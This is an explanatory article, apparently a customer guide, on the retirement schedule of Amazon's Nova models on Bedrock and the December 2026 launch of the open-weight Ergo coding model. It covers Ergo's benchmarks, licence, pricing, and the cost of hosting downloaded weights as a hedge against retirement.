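| Nova Multimodal Embeddings | Search across different media | October 2025 | October 2026 |
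| Nova 2 Lite | Everyday reasoning tasks | 2 December 2025 | 2 December 2026 |
| Nova 2 Sonic | Spoken conversation | 2 December 2025 | 2 December 2026 |
| Nova 2.5 Sonic | Spoken conversation | 2026 | 2027, if it launched before 7 September; otherwise, see its model card |

In the last column, only Nova 2 Lite's date comes from a model card. Each of the other dates is 12 months after the model's launch, the period promised in Bedrock's older policy.

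AWS's November list still included Canvas and Reel more than a month after their end dates, so a model's presence on the list does not prove that it still works. There is better evidence for four of the remaining models. AWS's model card listed Nova 2 Lite as Active in the autumn, and an independent listing showed Micro, Lite and Pro as active in September. Customers using either of the two Sonic models or the embeddings model can check its status with the `list-foundation-models` command.

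Active status does not necessarily mean that Amazon is still improving a model. Nova 2.5 Sonic is the best evidence of further work on the family, since it did not exist at the end of 2025. But Amazon may have finished it before the reported change of strategy in July, so its release is weak evidence of later work. For the other six Active models, the only evidence of continued development is Amazon's general statement in July that it was still investing in the Nova models its customers relied on. That could mean new versions, or just enough engineering to keep the existing ones running.

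### How soon could Amazon retire them?

AWS's card for Nova 2 Lite lists an "EOL no sooner than" date of 2 December 2026, exactly one year after launch. The card lists no actual end date, and in it AWS promises a Legacy period of at least six months.

Amazon would have had to move Nova 2 Lite to Legacy by 2 June to give six months' notice of a retirement on 2 December. It had not done so by the autumn. Notice given after 2 June would end after 2 December, so the minimum no longer affected how soon Amazon could retire the model. If Amazon moved it to Legacy on 10 December, for example, customers could expect to keep it until at least 10 June 2027.

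The same calculation applies to the other remaining models that are still Active and past their minimum. AWS has broken the six-month promise before, but the known cases involved old Claude models.

Micro, Lite and Pro passed their minimum availability period in December 2025, and AWS still listed all three 11 months later. If Nova 2 Lite lasted as long as Canvas did, it would reach its end date in late September 2027. Amazon has published no plan to retire it then, so the date is only an illustration.

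Multimodal Embeddings would take the most work to replace of the seven. A search compares the lists of numbers the model produces, and lists from two different models can't be compared. A company with five million files in its search system would have to process them all again with the new model before switching.

### Nova 2 Pro, Nova Forge and Nova Act

Nova 2 Pro was not on AWS's November list, so it had almost certainly not reached general availability 11 months after its preview began. Business Insider did not name it among the models in maintenance mode, but customers in the preview had no clearer guarantee than those using Omni.

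In December 2025, Amazon launched Nova Forge and Nova Act, two services built around Nova models. Forge lets a company add its data at several stages of training, earlier than in ordinary fine-tuning, according to Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025). The aim is a model with deeper knowledge of one industry. Early customers included Booking.com, Reddit, Sony and Nimbus Therapeutics.

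Forge customers are more exposed to a retirement than most. Harvey (2025) noted in *Here's Everything AWS Announced at re:Invent 2025* that the finished models were locked to Bedrock. A company that spent a year building one could not move it to another provider if Amazon withdrew support.

Nova Act helps developers build agents that operate a web browser, for example to fill in forms on a supplier's website. Amazon (2025) claimed 90 percent reliability for automated browser tasks that early customers had built. At that rate, a company that ran 1,000 such tasks a day would have about 100 failures.

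Neither Forge nor Act was among the products that Business Insider named in July, but eWeek reported that Amazon's job cuts that month had affected model customisation, the kind of work Forge depends on. Bedrock's retirement policy covers models, so it sets no minimum life for either service. A company that relies on Forge or Act should check what notice its contract requires Amazon to give.

### What Ergo is

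Ergo is a text model for software engineering and for agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Amazon announced it at re:Invent in Las Vegas.

| | Amazon Ergo |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Text only |
| Size | 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion active per token |
| Context window | 1 million tokens |
| Longest output | 128,000 tokens |
| Speed on Bedrock | More than 400 tokens per second |
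| Price on Bedrock | $1 per million input tokens, $3 per million output tokens |
| Weights | Free to download |

Ergo uses a design called mixture of experts, which divides many of the model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) into separate groups and uses only a few of those groups for each token. Ergo therefore does about a twentieth of the calculation its full size would suggest, which makes it faster and cheaper to run.

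Amazon says that Ergo is more than twice as fast as models of similar ability (Fried, 2026, *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*). At 400 tokens per second, it can write a 500-token answer in a little over a second, or in five seconds if it first produces 1,500 tokens of reasoning. A faster version, Ergo Turbo, reaches 2,200 tokens per second on a new Amazon chip system. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reported that Turbo was in limited preview and that Amazon would announce Turbo's price later.

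The workload that cost $375 on Premier (100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens) costs $130 on Ergo. Three reasoning tokens for every answer token would raise that to $220. Nova 2 Lite is cheaper in both cases, at $55 and $130.

### Is Ergo the frontier model reported in July?

It probably is, or is at least the first result of the same project. Nobody at Amazon appears to have confirmed the connection, but the people and dates fit.

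Ergo comes from Amazon Frontier Model Research. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Amazon had assembled the team 11 months earlier under Peter DeSantis. Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, told Fried that Ergo was the first model from a new "production line" Amazon began building at about the same time. By both accounts, the work began around January 2026, just after DeSantis took over Amazon's AI group and about two months before the first Nova retirement notices.

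Business Insider's sources, who named Pieter Abbeel as the project's leader, may have meant a more powerful model that Amazon has yet to release. They described a model that could compete with the best available, which Ergo does not do on most tests. Wood also said that Amazon had "high ambition for Ergo itself and future models".

### How good is Ergo?

Amazon published 12 test results for Ergo. The table compares Ergo with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and with two leading closed models. The higher of the two open models' scores is in bold.

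| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon's private tests** | | | | |
| AI SWE | **65.4** | 58.6 | 80.8 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | **20.5** | 13.1 | 44.9 | 60.1 |
| Code Quality | **32.1** | 28.1 | 45.2 | 49.6 |
| **Public coding tests** | | | | |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | **77.9** | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | **31.5** | 29.3 | 65.5 | 62.3 |
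| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | **63.3** | 58.3 | 65.2 |
| ProgramBench | 23.5 | **24.1** | 54.8 | 68.8 |
| **Public science and machine-learning tests** | | | | |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | **35.7** | 67.9 | 61.2 |
| FrontierML | 24.5 | **29.6** | 42.9 | 57.5 |
| **Public tests of office work** | | | | |
| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0 | **73.3** | 68.5 | 69.5 |
| GDPval-AA 1.0 | 86.2 | **89.0** | 87.5 | 90.8 |
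| Briefcase-AA 1.1 (Elo rating) | 1615 | **1672** | 1570 | 1797 |

Ergo beat Kimi on all three of Amazon's private tests, but Kimi won eight of the nine public ones. Amazon argues that its private tests are the most objective measure, because it drew them from real work across its businesses and kept their data out of training. Keeping the data out of training guards against a model having already seen the answers. But Amazon also chose the tasks, and outsiders can't check whether they suit Ergo.

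Amazon's main claim is accurate. Among the open-weight models it compared, Ergo came first or second on all seven coding tests. However, Ergo came sixth of eight on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. Some companies used Premier for reports and correspondence, which are not the kind of work Ergo does best.

Independent results also favour Kimi. *Amazon Ergo* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, reports that Ergo scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. It also notes that Amazon left DeepSeek's models out of its comparison and that DeSantis conceded that the best closed models were ahead. In *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026), Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone".

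Amazon's comparison includes no Nova model, so it doesn't show how much better Ergo is than Premier or Nova 2 Lite. The older index scores for those two models may come from a different version of the index, so they may not be comparable with Ergo's 38.

Ergo compares better on speed and cost. On AI SWE, it averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi. Cost per task is a better guide for buyers than price per token, since a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses a lot of them.

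### Could Ergo replace the retired models?

| Retired model | Inputs | Outputs | Could Ergo replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | Text, images, video | Text | Only for work with text |
| Nova Canvas | Text, images | Images | No |
| Nova Reel | Text, images | Video | No |
| Nova Sonic | Speech | Speech, text | No |

Ergo also launched too late. Premier's end date was 78 days earlier, and the end date for Canvas and Reel was 62 days earlier. Premier's customers should already have moved to another model by December.

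Ergo may still be a sensible second move for some of them. A company that used Premier to review large amounts of code gets the same million-token context window and an output limit about five times as high. It should first check that its work doesn't depend on images. Ergo can't read a scanned contract, for example, unless other software has turned the scan into text.

Language could be another obstacle. Amazon lists English as Ergo's only language on Hugging Face, a site where companies share AI models. The model may well handle others, but a company that used Premier to answer customers in Spanish should test Ergo in Spanish before switching.

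According to KIberblick, customers in Frankfurt and Zurich can use Ergo only through global routing, so AWS may process their requests anywhere in the world. Nova 2 Lite has an EU-only option and accepts images and video, which makes it the better choice for many former Premier customers in Europe.

### What the licence allows

Ergo has its own licence, which is generous but not open source. Companies may use the model commercially, fine-tune it, change it, and sell the result. They must include the licence with every copy but don't have to credit Amazon.

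The main restriction is that a company offering Ergo to others through an API needs a separate agreement with Amazon if its revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months. The limit applies to the whole group's revenue, so a large telecoms company that sold access to Ergo as a sideline would need an agreement even if it earned only $50,000 from the model. A software company that uses Ergo for the support chat in its own product is not affected.

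Amazon also forbids users to remove the model's safeguards. Versions without them were already circulating on Hugging Face the day after the launch, and a company that uses one breaks the licence. For decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law, Amazon requires human oversight, testing and a notice to the application's users. It says it did not design or test Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as choosing between job applicants.

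The licence has no rule that bans or clearly permits customers to train other models on Ergo's answers. Companies that used Premier as a teacher for distillation and need a new one should ask Amazon before using Ergo for this.

### Protection against another retirement

AWS can remove Ergo from Bedrock, as it removed Premier, but a company that has downloaded the weights can keep running the same version. Its prompts and tests stay valid, and it can choose when to change models. It can also keep running a version it has fine-tuned itself, which customers who fine-tuned Canvas could not do.

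If AWS retired Ergo, customers without their own hardware could keep using the model by moving to another provider. By 3 December, two days after the launch, nine providers were offering it, according to the price tracker *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The cheapest charged $0.90 and $2.70 per million tokens, 10 percent less than Bedrock. The services differ, however. Featherless charged the same as Bedrock but limited the context window to about 262,000 tokens, which would not suit a company that sends very long documents.

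Relying on other providers protects a company less than keeping its own copy of the weights. Any provider can drop the model when demand falls, and the larger ones need Amazon's agreement to offer it. A cautious company can download the weights now, while they are easy to get, even if it plans to use Bedrock for years. The smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes, so it fits on a one-terabyte drive.

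Running that copy is much harder. The software has to keep all 1.1 trillion parameters in memory, even though it uses only 55 billion at a time, because each token may need a different part of the model. KIberblick puts the minimum at four GB300 or eight B200 processors, which are Nvidia's chips for data centres. (Hugging Face's automatic label gives the size as 598 billion parameters, probably because of the way the compressed files store the numbers. It does not mean that the model needs half the hardware.)

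If a company could rent B200s for $4 an hour each, eight of them would cost about $23,000 for a 30-day month, whether or not anybody used the model. The same money would pay for the $130 example workload on Bedrock 177 times. Running Ergo on their own servers or rented ones therefore makes sense for most companies only if they have very heavy traffic, already own such servers, or can't send their data to a provider.

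Software support for Ergo was also immature at launch. Companies usually run open-weight models with a serving program such as SGLang or vLLM, and vLLM supported Ergo only in a pre-release version. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's warning that it was unclear how easy Ergo would initially be to run elsewhere, since Amazon had optimised it for its own chips. A company that wants Ergo as a backup should test its copy on rented hardware for a day before needing it.

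On Bedrock, Ergo falls under the policy for models launched on or after 7 September 2026. Customers can find its earliest end date and notice period on its model card. If the notice period is 45 days, they would have little time to rent servers and set up a downloaded copy.
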